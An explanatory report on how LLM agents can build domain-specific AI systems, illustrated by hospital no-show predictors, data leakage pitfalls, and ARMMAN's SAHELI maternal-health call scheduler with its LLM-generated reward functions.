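# LLM Agents That Build Domain-Specific AI Systems: What They Speed Up, Whom They Leave Out and What Can Go Wrong

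## What it means for an agent to build an AI system

Clinics lose treatment time when patients miss appointments, and many would like to know in advance which patients will do so. In machine learning, a program analyzes past appointments to find a rule that estimates how likely a patient is to miss a coming one. Building such a predictor used to require people who could write that program. Since the mid-2020s, clinics have also been able to give the job to an agent, a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to plan work, write code and run it. The clinic gives the agent its records and a description of the problem, and the agent returns a predictor that the clinic can run.

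This arrangement contains two AI systems. The base-level system is the one the clinic uses, here the no-show predictor. The meta-level agent is the LLM-based agent that designs, builds, tests or modifies it. In *Towards Foundation-model-based Multiagent System to Accelerate AI for Social Impact*, Zhao, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction for work with nonprofits. Usage varies, and in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, Khurana (2026) uses "meta-agents" for agents that plan and supervise the work of other agents.

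### The stages of an AI project

*From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) describes every stage of a project on patient no-shows at the University Hospital of Zurich, where patients missed about one in six outpatient magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) appointments.

Such a project begins with problem formulation, which means deciding what the system should predict, for whom, under which constraints and how to measure success. The Zurich team had to define even a missed appointment. It counted patients as no-shows if they gave less than two days' notice or none, because short notice leaves schedulers little chance to refill the slot. The team also decided to use the predictions to make about ten reminder calls a week to the patients at highest risk.

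Another clinic with the same wish might formulate a different problem. *Development of an evidence-based model for predicting patient, provider, and appointment factors* describes a rural health system that used its no-show scores to recommend overbooking, up to two extra patients per provider per day. A needless double booking leaves a patient in the waiting room, whereas a needless reminder call only wastes a minute. In *From No-Show Prediction to Operational Action*, Burlea, Buzea and colleagues (2026) used data on 196,018 appointments at a dental clinic in Riyadh and asked which ones to follow up if staff had time for only a tenth of them. Ranking appointments by the probability of a no-show caught 15.9 per cent of the scheduled minutes that patients went on to miss. Multiplying that probability by the length of the appointment raised the share to 23.0 per cent with the same data, because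 the ranking now targeted lost minutes rather than the number of missed appointments.

The next step is to prepare the data. The Zurich database had no column showing whether a patient had come. It held 300,862 records of status changes ("requested", "scheduled", "completed") for 48,024 appointments, so the team had to write a program to work out each appointment's outcome from these records. They checked its output against appointments they had looked up one by one. Agreement with these manual records was 59.0 per cent for the first version and 99.7 per cent for the corrected one. A predictor trained on the first version's output would have learned from many wrong answers, and its test score might not have revealed the problem, because the test data would have contained the same errors.

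The next steps are to choose a method and train the model. A method is a general procedure for turning examples into a rule. McMahon and colleagues compared logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, with random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees. During training, the computer applies the method to the examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the known outcomes as closely as possible. In this study, the examples were past appointments, each described by 14 facts, including the patient's age, the distance to the hospital and the share of earlier appointments missed.

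One of the team's evaluation measures was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen missed appointment than to a randomly chosen kept one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. XGBoost reached 0.65. Nearly four of the ten patients it ranked highest each week missed their appointments, compared with fewer than two expected in a random pick of ten.

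Deployment is the stage at which a system enters daily use. In Zurich it began with a trial in which the team ran the model on 5,882 live appointments over 13 months without acting on its output. The AUC fell to 0.61, partly because of data drift, a change over time in the cases that reach a model. Prostate scans made up 2 to 3 per cent of appointments in the training years but nearly 10 per cent by the end of the project. Monitoring, the last stage, involves watching for such changes and retraining the model when they occur.

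After the rehearsal, staff tested the reminder calls for nine months. They called 274 high-risk patients, 116 of whom did not pick up, and compared all 274 with 460 high-risk patients who were not called. In the first group 21.9 per cent missed their appointments, compared with 22.0 per cent in the second. The predictor worked about as well as such predictors usually do, but the scanner was idle as often as before. Building the model faster would not have shortened the 22 months of testing much, because both tests had to wait for the appointments to take place.

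### Development data, held-out data and leakage

A model can score well on its training examples by memorizing them, so a project needs examples that were not used to train it. Development data are examples the builder may look at and tune on. Held-out data are examples that someone keeps from the builder and uses only to judge the finished system. The Zurich team held out a random fifth of its appointments.

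The protection fails if there is data leakage, meaning that the model is developed with information it will not have in use. Suppose that a patient kept two appointments and missed the next two, and that the builder computes the patient's no-show rate over the whole file. The row for the third appointment then shows a rate of 50 per cent, but when the clinic would have had to decide whether to call, the rate was zero out of two. The 50 per cent includes the missed appointment that the model is supposed to predict, so a model that relies on this column will score better in the test than in use. Holding out a fifth of the rows does not help, because their rates are computed the same way.

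The Riyadh data contained less obvious candidates. One column recorded the weather on the day of the appointment, which nobody knows when the reminder calls go out. Another recorded the status of text messages to the patient, which may reflect something the clinic did about the appointment rather than a fact about the patient beforehand. Burlea and colleagues left both out of their main model. Finding such columns requires knowing when each value enters the clinic's database, and the file seldom includes that information.

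Leakage can also come from how the builder splits the data. A random split puts appointments from the same month, and often from the same patient, in both the training and test sets. Burlea and colleagues therefore split by date, using January to August for training and November and December for testing. The Zurich split was random, which may explain some of the fall from 0.65 to 0.61.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect of different kinds of leakage by running analyses twice on each of up to 2,047 public datasets, once cleanly and once with a single deliberate fault. The fault that textbooks stress most, using the test rows to help rescale the columns, changed the AUC by no more than 0.005. Trying several model configurations and keeping the one with the best held-out score raised it by 0.040 on average, and inflated it in 92 per cent of the datasets. The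 Zurich model scored 0.15 above chance, so an error of that size would have made up more than a quarter of its apparent skill. Roth cites a running survey by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that had found 648 published papers in 30 fields affected by leakage by mid-2024.

Roth's result applies to agents because an agent can try dozens of versions in an afternoon. If it can read the held-out score after each one, the held-out data become development data.

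### AutoML and its fixed menu

Software automated parts of this work well before LLMs could write usable code. AutoML (automated machine learning) tools fit a model to a given dataset by searching through models and settings that people specified in advance. *AutoGluon-Tabular* (2020) introduced one of the best-known of these tools, which does the whole job with three lines of code. The user only supplies a table and the name of the column to predict. AutoGluon does very little searching, and instead, according to *AMLB* (2022), a benchmark of AutoML tools, it trains a predetermined set of models and combines their predictions in layers.

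AutoML could have compared the three methods for the Zurich team, but the team would still have had to supply the table, with its column of correct outcomes, and the two-day rule behind that column. *AutoML to Date and Beyond* (2020) found the same limit in the tools of its time. None automated task formulation, and few automated prediction engineering, the work of turning raw records into labelled examples. *A General Recipe for Automated Machine Learning in Practice* (2023) examined the field's review articles and found that these two stages were still the least explored.

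### LLM pipelines with assigned roles

LLMs made it possible to start building an AI system from a sentence instead of a table of data. Two systems published in 2025 did this by dividing the project among several LLM agents, each with a fixed role.

*AutoML-Agent*, by Trirat, Jeong and Hwang, is designed for non-experts, who might make a request such as "Build a model to detect spam messages". A manager agent checks whether the request is clear and asks the user for clarification if needed. A prompt agent converts the request into a structured form, and the manager looks up relevant knowledge and uses both to draw up several plans. A data agent and a model agent then use the LLM to estimate how the steps in each plan would turn out, without running them. The manager picks the most promising plan, and an operation agent then writes and debugs the actual code. This saves a great deal of computing,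 but the choice of plan depends on the LLM's predictions about the data.

*MLZero* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2025), a system built at Amazon Web Services, takes a folder of raw files and, optionally, instructions, and returns predictions, the code and a log of the run. Three of its nine agents sort the files, identify the task and choose a suitable machine-learning library (a package of ready-made code). Others look up condensed tutorials for that library, keep a record of earlier errors and suggest fixes, while a coder agent writes the program and an executer agent runs it. The cycle repeats until the program runs successfully or the system reaches its limit on attempts. On 25 tasks with raw data, MLZero had a success rate of 92 per cent.

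The tasks MLZero can handle still depend on a fixed set of libraries that people have registered with it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks in a set of data-science competitions fell outside those libraries. *iML* (2026), a paper on a competing system, reports that MLZero scored 0.00 on 9 of 16 tasks and attributes this to MLZero's reliance on AutoGluon.

### General coding agents and their working loop

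By 2026 many builders had dropped the assigned roles and were using general coding agents, which companies sell for ordinary programming. The program around the LLM, its scaffold, can be simple. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold sends the LLM the user's request and a list of tools, such as a command line. The LLM replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool. If the LLM requests a tool, the scaffold runs that tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the LLM. This can happen hundreds of times before the LLM sends its final message.

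With the records of a clinic, the loop would go roughly like this:

1. The agent reads the task: estimate, three days before each appointment, the chance that the patient will miss it, and deliver a program that ranks next week's schedule.
2. It inspects the data by listing the files, printing some rows and counting missing values.
3. It writes code that turns the records into a table and trains a first, simple model.
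4. It runs the code. If the code crashes, the error message becomes part of the LLM's next input.
5. It reads the score, which it computes on a portion of the development data that it has set aside for itself.
6. It revises the columns, the method or the settings, and goes back to running the code.
7. It delivers the program, with a message about what it did.

Running the code exposes only some mistakes. In Khurana's example, a filter drops 95 per cent of the rows without raising an error, so the loop continues and the resulting score covers only the remaining 5 per cent.

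*Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (Chen, Zeng and Barros, 2026) defines such a job unusually explicitly, for machines instead of patients. The agents receive a task description that states the inputs, the target and the measure of success, along with labelled data from some of the machines and a command line. They have two hours to produce a program that runs. They can check beforehand whether it runs, but they aren't told its score on the hidden machines, which closes the route to leakage that Roth found so damaging. The strongest agent needed 32 minutes of active time on average, and agents of this kind outscored AutoML.

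Chen and colleagues chose plain command-line agents because earlier work had found that, with a strong LLM, these do as well as elaborate scaffolds. Weaker models still gain from the extra structure. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), general coding agents received 250 examples and the whole task of learning from them. Large models did well, and each run cost $0.39 to $1.02. Small models had error rates 3 to 4 percentage points higher than in a purpose-built scaffold. The large models often went beyond preset options by writing their own search programs, and in several cases agents tried to download existing learning software.

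### Speed, participation and checking

Research on using LLMs to build AI systems has concentrated on the middle of the project, when models are built and evaluated. Chintakunta, Nascimento and Guimaraes (2025), in *Large Language Models in the Data Science Lifecycle*, found 33 papers on this work, compared with 3 on defining the problem and 1 on deployment. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a survey, also calls the agents for deployment and monitoring immature. In Zurich, those stages took 22 months.

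A request in plain language opens the work, in principle, to domain experts, who know the field where the system will be used but need not know machine learning. In a clinic, that might be the scheduling coordinator who calls patients. Projects differ in whether the coordinator decides what counts as a no-show or only types in a request whose terms somebody else has set.

The agent delivers a program and a score, and the score can be wrong for a reason that neither the coordinator nor a programmer would notice alone. The coordinator knows when the text messages go out but may not be able to read the code that uses them, and a programmer who can read the code may not know when the messages are sent.

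## A health-call scheduler built by hand in India

ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit for the health of mothers and infants, has to decide every week whom to phone. It has far more people to choose from than the staff in Zurich, whose calls to the patients most likely to miss their scans changed almost nothing. Between 2020 and 2025, ARMMAN worked with researchers, mainly from Google and Harvard University, on a program that makes this choice, called SAHELI (System for Allocating Healthcare-resources Efficiently under Limited Interventions), which is Hindi for "female friend". The project began before LLM agents could build such systems, and the team published papers on most of its stages, so it shows how much work is involved when people build one by hand.

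### More mothers than calls

ARMMAN's mMitra programme sends pregnant women and new mothers a weekly recorded voice message with health advice suited to the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. About 90 per cent of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a chapter on the whole project, reports that 22 per cent drop out within three months. Others stay enrolled but hardly listen. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that about 40 per cent of women listened for more than 30 seconds to fewer than half of the calls they answered.

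A live call from a health worker can bring some of them back. Verma, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs*, quote a health worker's explanation: "Women don't remember that they registered by the time they go home." The team reached 134 people who remembered such a call from a year earlier. Half said they listened more because they knew more about the programme. A tenth said the worker had updated the delivery date, so the right messages arrived.

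ARMMAN has too few workers to call every woman who enrolls. *Expanding impact of mobile health programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 20,000 women were enrolling each month by 2023, while staff could call 1,000 a week.

Like the Zurich predictor, the project's first model estimated which women were likely to drop out. Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) explain in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* that they gave it up because the list of high-risk women can be very long and the model offers no way to choose from it each week. A high risk of dropping out also doesn't mean that a call would help.

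### A priority score for each mother

The team replaced the predictor with a restless multi-armed bandit, a mathematical model for sharing out a limited resource over time. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces many machines and can play only a few at a time, and the machines are restless because they change even when nobody plays them. In SAHELI each mother is one machine, and to play is to phone her. The model has five parts:

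- **States.** A mother is engaging (1) in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and not engaging (0) otherwise.
- **Actions.** Each week a health worker either calls her (1) or does not (0).
- **Transition probabilities.** These are the chances that she moves from one state to the other by the next week. Four numbers describe her completely: her chance of engaging next week from each of the two states, with and without a call.
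- **Budget.** The number of calls in a week cannot exceed K.
- **Reward.** Each mother who is engaging in a given week counts as 1, and the aim is to make the total over all mothers and weeks as large as possible, with later weeks counting slightly less.

An exact solution is out of reach, because the best plan depends on the states of all the mothers at once, and a few thousand mothers with two states each have more combinations than any computer could list. The standard shortcut, which the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988, scores each mother separately. Imagine that the planner receives a payment λ for every week in which nobody calls her. If the payment is small, calling her is still the better choice, and if it is large enough, it is better to leave her alone. Her Whittle index is the payment at which the two choices are worth the same:

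W(s) = the smallest λ for which Q(s, no call) = Q(s, call)

Here s is her current state, and Q is the total expected reward, including payments, from taking that action now and the best actions from then on. Each week the program ranks all mothers by index and puts the top K on the list.

Take three mothers and a single call to make this week. The probabilities are invented.

| Mother | This week | Chance of engaging next week, no call | Chance with a call | Gain |
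|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not engaging | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| B | Not engaging | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| C | Engaging | 90% | 95% | 5 points |

Calling A would probably be wasted, since she is unlikely to listen either way, though a rule that targets risk would choose her because she is the least engaged. C will probably listen without a call, so the call should go to B. If only next week mattered, B's index would be 0.30, because a reward of that size for not calling her would equal what the call adds.

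The index also takes account of later weeks, which can change the order. Suppose a call would raise the chance of a fourth mother, D, listening from 40 to 75 per cent, a gain of 35 points. Over one week she is a better choice than B, whose gain is 30 points. But listening one week makes D only slightly more likely to listen the next, with a 50 per cent chance compared with 40 per cent after a week without. B is much more likely to continue, with a 90 per cent chance after a week of listening. D's gain therefore shrinks to 3.5 points in the second week, while B's shrinks only to 21, and then to about 15 in the third. Added up over all weeks, with no further calls and no discounting, one call produces 0.39 extra weeks of listening from D and 1.0 from B.

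Mate and colleagues tested the same point in a simulation with two kinds of mothers. Some missed messages now and then but returned without help, and others might leave for good once they stopped. A planner that looked only one week ahead could do worse than choosing mothers at random, while the Whittle index did well throughout.

### Why the more accurate predictor can choose worse

The index requires four probabilities for each mother, and nobody knows them for a woman who has just enrolled. ARMMAN had only her registration details, such as age, education, income, number of children and stage of pregnancy. It also had few records of what happens after a call, because most women had never received one. For the first trial, Mate and colleagues sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 groups by how their listening changed from week to week without calls. They then trained a model to assign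 new women to a group from their registration details. Women in the same group shared the same probabilities.

This approach is an example of two-stage learning. In the first stage, the computer trains a model on the recorded histories to predict the probabilities. In the second, it computes the indices from those probabilities and picks the top K. The training in the first stage doesn't take into account how the predictions will be used.

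A predictor with smaller errors can lead to a worse choice. Suppose that a call would add 30 points for one mother and 25 for another, and that there is time for only one call. A predictor that estimates the gains at 26 and 28 points is off by at most 4 points, but it picks the wrong mother. A predictor that estimates them at 50 and 20 is off by as much as 20 points and picks the right one. Only errors that move someone across the cut-off affect who gets called, but the usual training procedure gives the same weight to reducing all the others.

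Decision-focused learning instead trains the predictor on the quality of the final choice. The computer predicts the probabilities, calculates the indices, selects which mothers to call and estimates how much they would have listened. It then adjusts the predictor to raise that estimate. Because the records were made under a different calling rule, the estimate gives more weight to histories in which the actual calls resemble those the new rule would have made.

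To know which way to adjust the predictor's internal numbers (w), the computer has to trace their effect through every step, which the chain rule of calculus breaks into four factors:

d(listening)/dw = d(listening)/d(calls) × d(calls)/d(indices) × d(indices)/d(probabilities) × d(probabilities)/dw

Two of these factors caused trouble. A small change in an index usually leaves the list of calls unchanged and occasionally swaps one mother for another, so there is no slope to follow. In *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), Wang, Verma and colleagues replaced the sharp cut-off in training with a soft one that gives each mother a probability of receiving a call. Computers usually find the Whittle index by trial and error, which gives no slope either. Wang and colleagues showed that the index also solves a set of linear equations in the transition probabilities,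 which give the slope. Their method's computing time grows in proportion to the number of mothers, whereas that of earlier methods grew exponentially, and they failed at 30 mothers.

The researchers compared the two kinds of training on ARMMAN's past data, with groups of 639 mothers and 18 calls a week for seven weeks. The two-stage predictor fitted the histories better. Compared with making no calls, the 126 calls it chose would have led to about 15 more messages heard, roughly the same as calls made at random. The calls chosen by the decision-focused predictor would have led to about 50 more.

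### The trials

The first large trial began in April 2021, with 23,003 women in three groups. For seven weeks, health workers called about 225 women a week in each of two groups. The women to be called were chosen by the scheduler in one group and by order of enrolment in the other. The third group received no calls from health workers. Women in all three groups continued to get the recorded messages, and the callers did not know which group a woman belonged to.

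Mate and colleagues counted engagement drops. A woman who was engaging at the start adds one drop for each later week in which she is not, and a woman who was not engaging at the start subtracts one for each later week in which she is. The group without calls had 1,944 drops. The scheduler's group had 622 fewer (32 per cent), and the group called in order of enrolment had 101 fewer (5 per cent).

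The scheduler behaved much as in the example above. In the first week, it sent every call to women who were not engaging, all from four of the 40 groups, which had a good chance of responding. By the seventh week, 31.2 per cent of these women were engaging, compared with 13.7 per cent of the women who had not been engaging and whom staff had called in order of enrolment.

The statistical support is moderate. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the method had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value was 0.044 for the comparison with no calls and 0.098 for the comparison with calls in order of enrolment, which tests the scheduler itself rather than the effect of calling.

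A later trial tested decision-focused learning on 9,000 women in three groups of 3,000. For six weeks, a two-stage scheduler assigned 300 calls a week in one group, a decision-focused scheduler assigned the same number in another, and the third group received none. Verma and colleagues report 1,765 drops in the group without calls. The decision-focused scheduler reduced drops by 31 per cent and the two-stage scheduler by 10 per cent. This agrees with the result on past data, and ARMMAN adopted the decision-focused version. The two trials also show how much such effects vary. Two-stage scheduling reduced drops by 32 per cent in 2021, with enough calls for a fifth of the group, and by 10 per cent in the later trial, with enough for three-fifths.

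SAHELI had meanwhile gone into regular use in April 2022, and it went on to serve more than 350,000 mothers. In a 2023 paper, Verma and colleagues followed 5,000 of them for three months, alongside an equal group who received no calls. Drops were 30.5 per cent lower in the group that received calls. Women in that group listened for about 12 seconds more on average over the three months, and the quarter who had listened least beforehand listened for 39 seconds more.

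Gains of that size leave open whether anyone's health improves. As *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) points out, the team had always measured success by listening. That study looked for effects on health and was inconclusive. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, describe a larger attempt with 34,453 women. Health workers called women from the scheduler's list in one half. The team also ran the scheduler on the other half without making the calls, to find the women it would have chosen there. Interviewers who did not know the groups later completed a survey of 23 questions with 1,554 women. The team highlighted three results:

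| Question | No call | Call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron tablets after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium tablets after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby's weight at birth (score) | 0.766 | 0.836 | 0.008 |

Verma and colleagues call all three improvements significant, but the iron result has a p-value of 0.098, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The other two are weaker than they look because, with 23 questions, about one should fall below 0.05 by chance alone. The strictest common correction for this would lower the threshold to about 0.002, which none of the three meets. The figures also come from only the first two of three cohorts. Dasgupta and colleagues found no significant difference in the third, which they attribute to women in that cohort listening more from the start. Finally, the surveyed women in the call group had all picked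 up the health worker's call, so they had been selected for willingness in a way the comparison group had not.

The question about birth weight also has a problem. Dasgupta and colleagues treat it as a test of what mothers know, but they scored an answer as correct only if the weight was 2.5 (presumably kilograms) or more, so a mother who accurately reported a lighter baby would have lost the point. When interviewers asked mothers whether they knew the weight at all, 99 per cent in both groups said yes. The evidence that SAHELI keeps women listening is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it changes what they do.

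### What took people's time

A good part of the project was coding. The team wrote programs to clean the data, form the groups, compute the indices, run the whole sequence on a rented server each week and send the list to an app on the health workers' phones. General coding agents now take on this kind of work. Decision-focused learning also required new mathematics. Verma and colleagues reported in their 2022 paper that SAHELI had needed no manual intervention since launch.

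Even so, a year passed between the first trial and regular use. The team did not report how many hours the work took, but most of the lessons it drew from that year were about things other than code.

One was the choice of problem. After discussions with ARMMAN, the researchers decided to automate only the choice of whom to call and to leave the conversation with the mother to health workers. ARMMAN's experts also helped set the 30-second threshold that defines engagement.

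The reward is a single line of code that counts an engaged week equally for every mother, but ARMMAN wanted to favour women with less income and education. The team checked afterwards whether the calls did so, and found that illiterate women made up 2.8 per cent of those enrolled and 5.5 per cent of those called. This was fortunate, since the reward was not designed to favour them. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) adjusted the reward using feedback from a health expert who had seen which categories of women were getting calls. Most of the affected calls moved from low-risk to higher-risk mothers. Others have since used language models to rewrite the reward, but both methods require someone to decide first which mothers should count for more.

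Only people close to the programme could explain some patterns in the data. Listening in some groups rose or fell sharply within a week because of network outages. Some women never listened because ARMMAN had the wrong number for them or they were not pregnant. The researchers handled both problems with simple rules, leaving out groups whose average listening changed by more than 20 per cent in a week and skipping women who had not listened for six weeks. They learned how common outages were by visiting health workers in the field.

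The rule on repeat calls involved both kinds of work. At first the scheduler could select a woman again after three weeks. Pilot tests showed that a first call brought back 30 per cent of non-engaging women, but a repeat call three weeks later brought back only 20 per cent, so the team and ARMMAN agreed to wait 12 weeks. To keep track of the longer wait, the model needed 26 states per woman, which made the program slow. A programmer cut this to four states by treating the 12-week wait as permanent when computing the index, which made the computation 25 times faster.

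Testing also needed both partners. Results were once poor because ARMMAN had changed its database structure. The code could still produce a list, and ARMMAN's staff were better placed than the researchers to notice if it looked odd. The team responded by improving the documentation and setting clearer goals for each test.

The field trials took longest. Dasgupta and colleagues call careful evaluation in the field "extremely time consuming". The women in their trial enrolled from October 2023, and health workers called them between February and April 2024. The interviews lasted until the end of October 2024 because they covered the months after birth.

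## The proposal to automate such projects, and the parts that exist

Two of the researchers behind SAHELI, Aparna Taneja and Milind Tambe, proposed in December 2024 that LLM agents take over much of the work their team had done by hand. They made the proposal with Yunfan Zhao and Niclas Boehmer in the paper that separates meta-level agents from base-level systems. The paper sets out a research programme of six goals, called "visions", and reports no experiments. Researchers, mostly in Tambe's group at Harvard, have built and tested some of the parts, several before the proposal.

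### Why each project costs so much

Nonprofits usually have little data, and much of it is unreliable, so standard methods seldom fit. According to Zhao and colleagues, each team therefore builds its own system almost from scratch. To formulate the problem, researchers hold many rounds of discussions with the nonprofit and often visit the field. They need to learn which decisions are possible and how each one affects the people concerned, but few nonprofits have staff trained to explain this in a usable form. AI experts and domain experts then adapt a method to this one case. Before anyone uses the system, the AI experts design a simulation study, again from scratch, and the nonprofit's staff help test the result on top of their normal work.

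Zhao and colleagues regard the conversations with nonprofits as fundamental, but they want to speed up the part of the resulting modelling work that they consider repetitive. They concentrate on problems like ARMMAN's, in which an organization has to share out a limited resource. The agents would set up the existing mathematical tools that choose which mothers to call, rather than make that choice themselves.

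### What the agents would do

In the formulation phase, an agent would interview ARMMAN's staff and define the states, actions and reward for a model like SAHELI's. It could also talk to the mothers in their own languages, with no limit on its time. Zhao and colleagues hope that an LLM's general knowledge would help bring out unwritten facts. An agent that knew about telephone programmes might well have asked ARMMAN about network outages and wrong numbers, which the SAHELI team learned about partly in the field. It could not have learned from an interview that a second call after three weeks works less well than the first, because nobody knew this until ARMMAN ran a pilot.

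Three of the visions concern the system's design. One is a foundation model for resource allocation, a large model that researchers train once on many allocation problems and an agent then adapts to each new one. Zhao had already worked on a restless-bandit model of this kind, which researchers can adjust to programmes of different sizes. Under the proposal, an agent would also handle larger changes, such as new states or actions. SAHELI needed such a change when its longer wait between calls increased the number of states per woman from two to 26.

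Another is that the agent should design ways for the people or organizations in the model to share information. The example comes from wildlife protection, where rangers who patrol different areas could pool their observations of poaching.

The remaining design vision is fairness. The agent should recommend a system that does not discriminate against any group or leave disadvantaged people worse off. For ARMMAN, Zhao and colleagues suggest a rule that every woman receives enough attention within a certain time, together with an objective that favours those doing worst, such as maximin, which makes the lowest outcome as high as possible. They warn that LLMs may misunderstand abstract ideas of fairness, and that a rule applied blindly can make a programme much less effective. ARMMAN enrols far more women than its health workers can phone, so no scheduler could promise everyone a call. The example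 also combines non-discrimination on sensitive attributes with priority for women with low income and little education. These aims can conflict when two women could receive the last available call, so someone has to decide which aim comes first.

For testing, an agent would simulate the mothers. An LLM would receive a description of a woman, including her age and where she lives, and predict how she would respond to a call. Researchers could train it further on ARMMAN's records and then test a scheduler on thousands of simulated women, but the test is useful only if these women behave like real ones. After deployment, another agent would monitor changes in who enrols and how they behave. When it found a change, the nonprofit's experts would review the model's predictions, and their feedback, or feedback from another AI, would guide the correction.

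Zhao and colleagues require a human in every part of the system. They describe the human's role most specifically for monitoring, and they do not estimate how much of the experts' time the other phases would still take. Their examples from ARMMAN involve a problem that people had already solved. The interviewing agent is supposed to arrive at the model that SAHELI's researchers chose years earlier, so the example explains the idea but does not show that an agent could do it.

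### From a manager's sentence to a reward function

The most thoroughly tested part concerns the reward. SAHELI's formula counts every mother equally, although ARMMAN wanted to favour women with less income and education. In February 2024, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, presented a system in which a manager changes the formula by writing a sentence. It works in a loop:

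1. The manager writes, for example, "While still prioritizing all, slightly weight those who have had low education."
2. An LLM, Google's Gemini Pro, receives the sentence and a list of the facts that ARMMAN records about each woman. It writes a reward function as one line of code.
3. A program works out whom to call under this reward and runs the plan on simulated mothers, whose probabilities come from ARMMAN's records.
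4. The program adds up the weeks of listening and reports what share came from each age group, income bracket, level of education and so on.
5. The LLM compares these reports for several candidate functions and picks the one that best fits the sentence. Its choice becomes an example in the next round.

The sentence is the only thing a person has to supply.

Kong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Social Impact*, a later paper from Tambe's group, give an example of what such a function might look like. In simplified form it is:

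reward = engaged + 3 × (low education)

Here "engaged" is 1 if the mother listens that week and 0 if she does not, and "low education" is 1 if her schooling is at one of the two lowest levels. The following example has two mothers and one call, looks only one week ahead, and uses invented probabilities.

| Mother | Chance of listening, no call | Chance with a call | Value of the call, original reward | Value, formula as written | Value, bonus only for listening |
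|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 20% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Low education | 10% | 25% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The original reward sends the call to the mother with more schooling. Taken literally, so does the new formula. It credits the other mother with 3 points every week whether or not she listens, so a call does nothing to earn those points and her place in the ranking stays the same. The formula is probably shorthand for one in which the bonus depends on listening:

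reward = engaged × (1 + 3 × (low education))

A week of listening now counts 4 for the mother with low education and 1 for the other. The call to her is worth 4 × 0.15 = 0.60, so she moves ahead of the other mother. Every later week is also weighted by 4 for her, so her Whittle index is four times what it was.

The functions in Behari and colleagues' experiments do multiply the bonus by the mother's state. It is easy to miss when a function leaves this out, because both versions run without an error and look reasonable to someone who asked for more attention to women with little schooling. The report in step 4 would reveal the error, because the shares would not change.

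The number 3 also determines how strongly the scheduler favors women with low education. With a value of 3, it will call one of them even if calling someone else would produce almost four times as much extra listening. In this system, the LLM chooses that number based only on the word "slightly" and the simulated results.

### How well the functions matched the request

Behari and colleagues tested the system on 16 sentences, with probabilities from a group of 7,668 mothers whom ARMMAN had followed for seven weeks in 2022. They wrote a reward function for each sentence and used it as the correct answer. A score of 1 means the LLM's function led to results as good as theirs, judged by their function, and 0 means it did no better than calling women at random.

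| Request | SAHELI's equal reward | LLM's first attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the oldest women | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Favour women with low education | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Favour women who may be hard to reach for technical reasons | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Average of all 16 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The LLM's functions therefore came much closer to the requests than the fixed reward did. Revision significantly improved the score for half of the sentences. It made no clear difference for the request about education.

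These scores measure agreement with the researchers' reading of each sentence, and that reading is sometimes surprising. Their function for "slightly focus on the oldest" is 0.1 × engaged + 2 × engaged × (oldest group). It counts a week of listening as 2.1 for a woman in the oldest group and 0.1 for anyone else, a ratio of 21 to 1. One of the LLM's revised functions for the same sentence used a ratio of 1.2 to 1, which is arguably closer to what "slightly" means. The instructions to the LLM also included a sample answer with the same 0.1 and 2 as the researchers' functions, so some of the agreement may come from copying the sample.

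The request about technical difficulties was deliberately vague. The researchers had in mind women whose phone belongs to their husband or family. One of the LLM's first attempts favoured women who were illiterate, used their husband's phone or had asked for calls in the evening. Across all the revised attempts, only 6 per cent of the facts the LLM used matched the researchers', yet the score was 0.92. Behari and colleagues suggest that the LLM may have found other facts that correlate with the intended ones. A manager would still want to know that the LLM had interpreted the request differently, but could not tell this from the score.

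All of this took place in simulation and in English. ARMMAN did not use the system to schedule calls, and Behari and colleagues recommend that health experts monitor the simulated results for each group before anyone uses it that way.

### What happens to groups nobody mentioned

The number of calls is fixed, so every extra call to one group comes from another. To see who loses, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, asked the system of Behari and colleagues to favour women with low incomes. Those women benefited as intended, but highly educated women benefited less than before. Income and education are related, so a rule about one changes the results for the other. A manager might accept this effect, but would not have learned of it from the request.

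The LLM also had trouble with requests to favour two groups. When asked to favour both older women and women with low incomes, it sometimes chose a function that greatly helped one group and harmed the other, even though better candidates were available. Its choices were hard to predict.

Verma and colleagues responded by taking the final choice away from the LLM. The LLM still writes the candidate functions, 20 for each request, but a separate program scores every candidate on each part of the request, usually by simulation, and combines the scores by a rule that the user selects. The rules come from social choice theory, which studies how to turn several voters' preferences into one decision. Here each part of the request acts as a voter.

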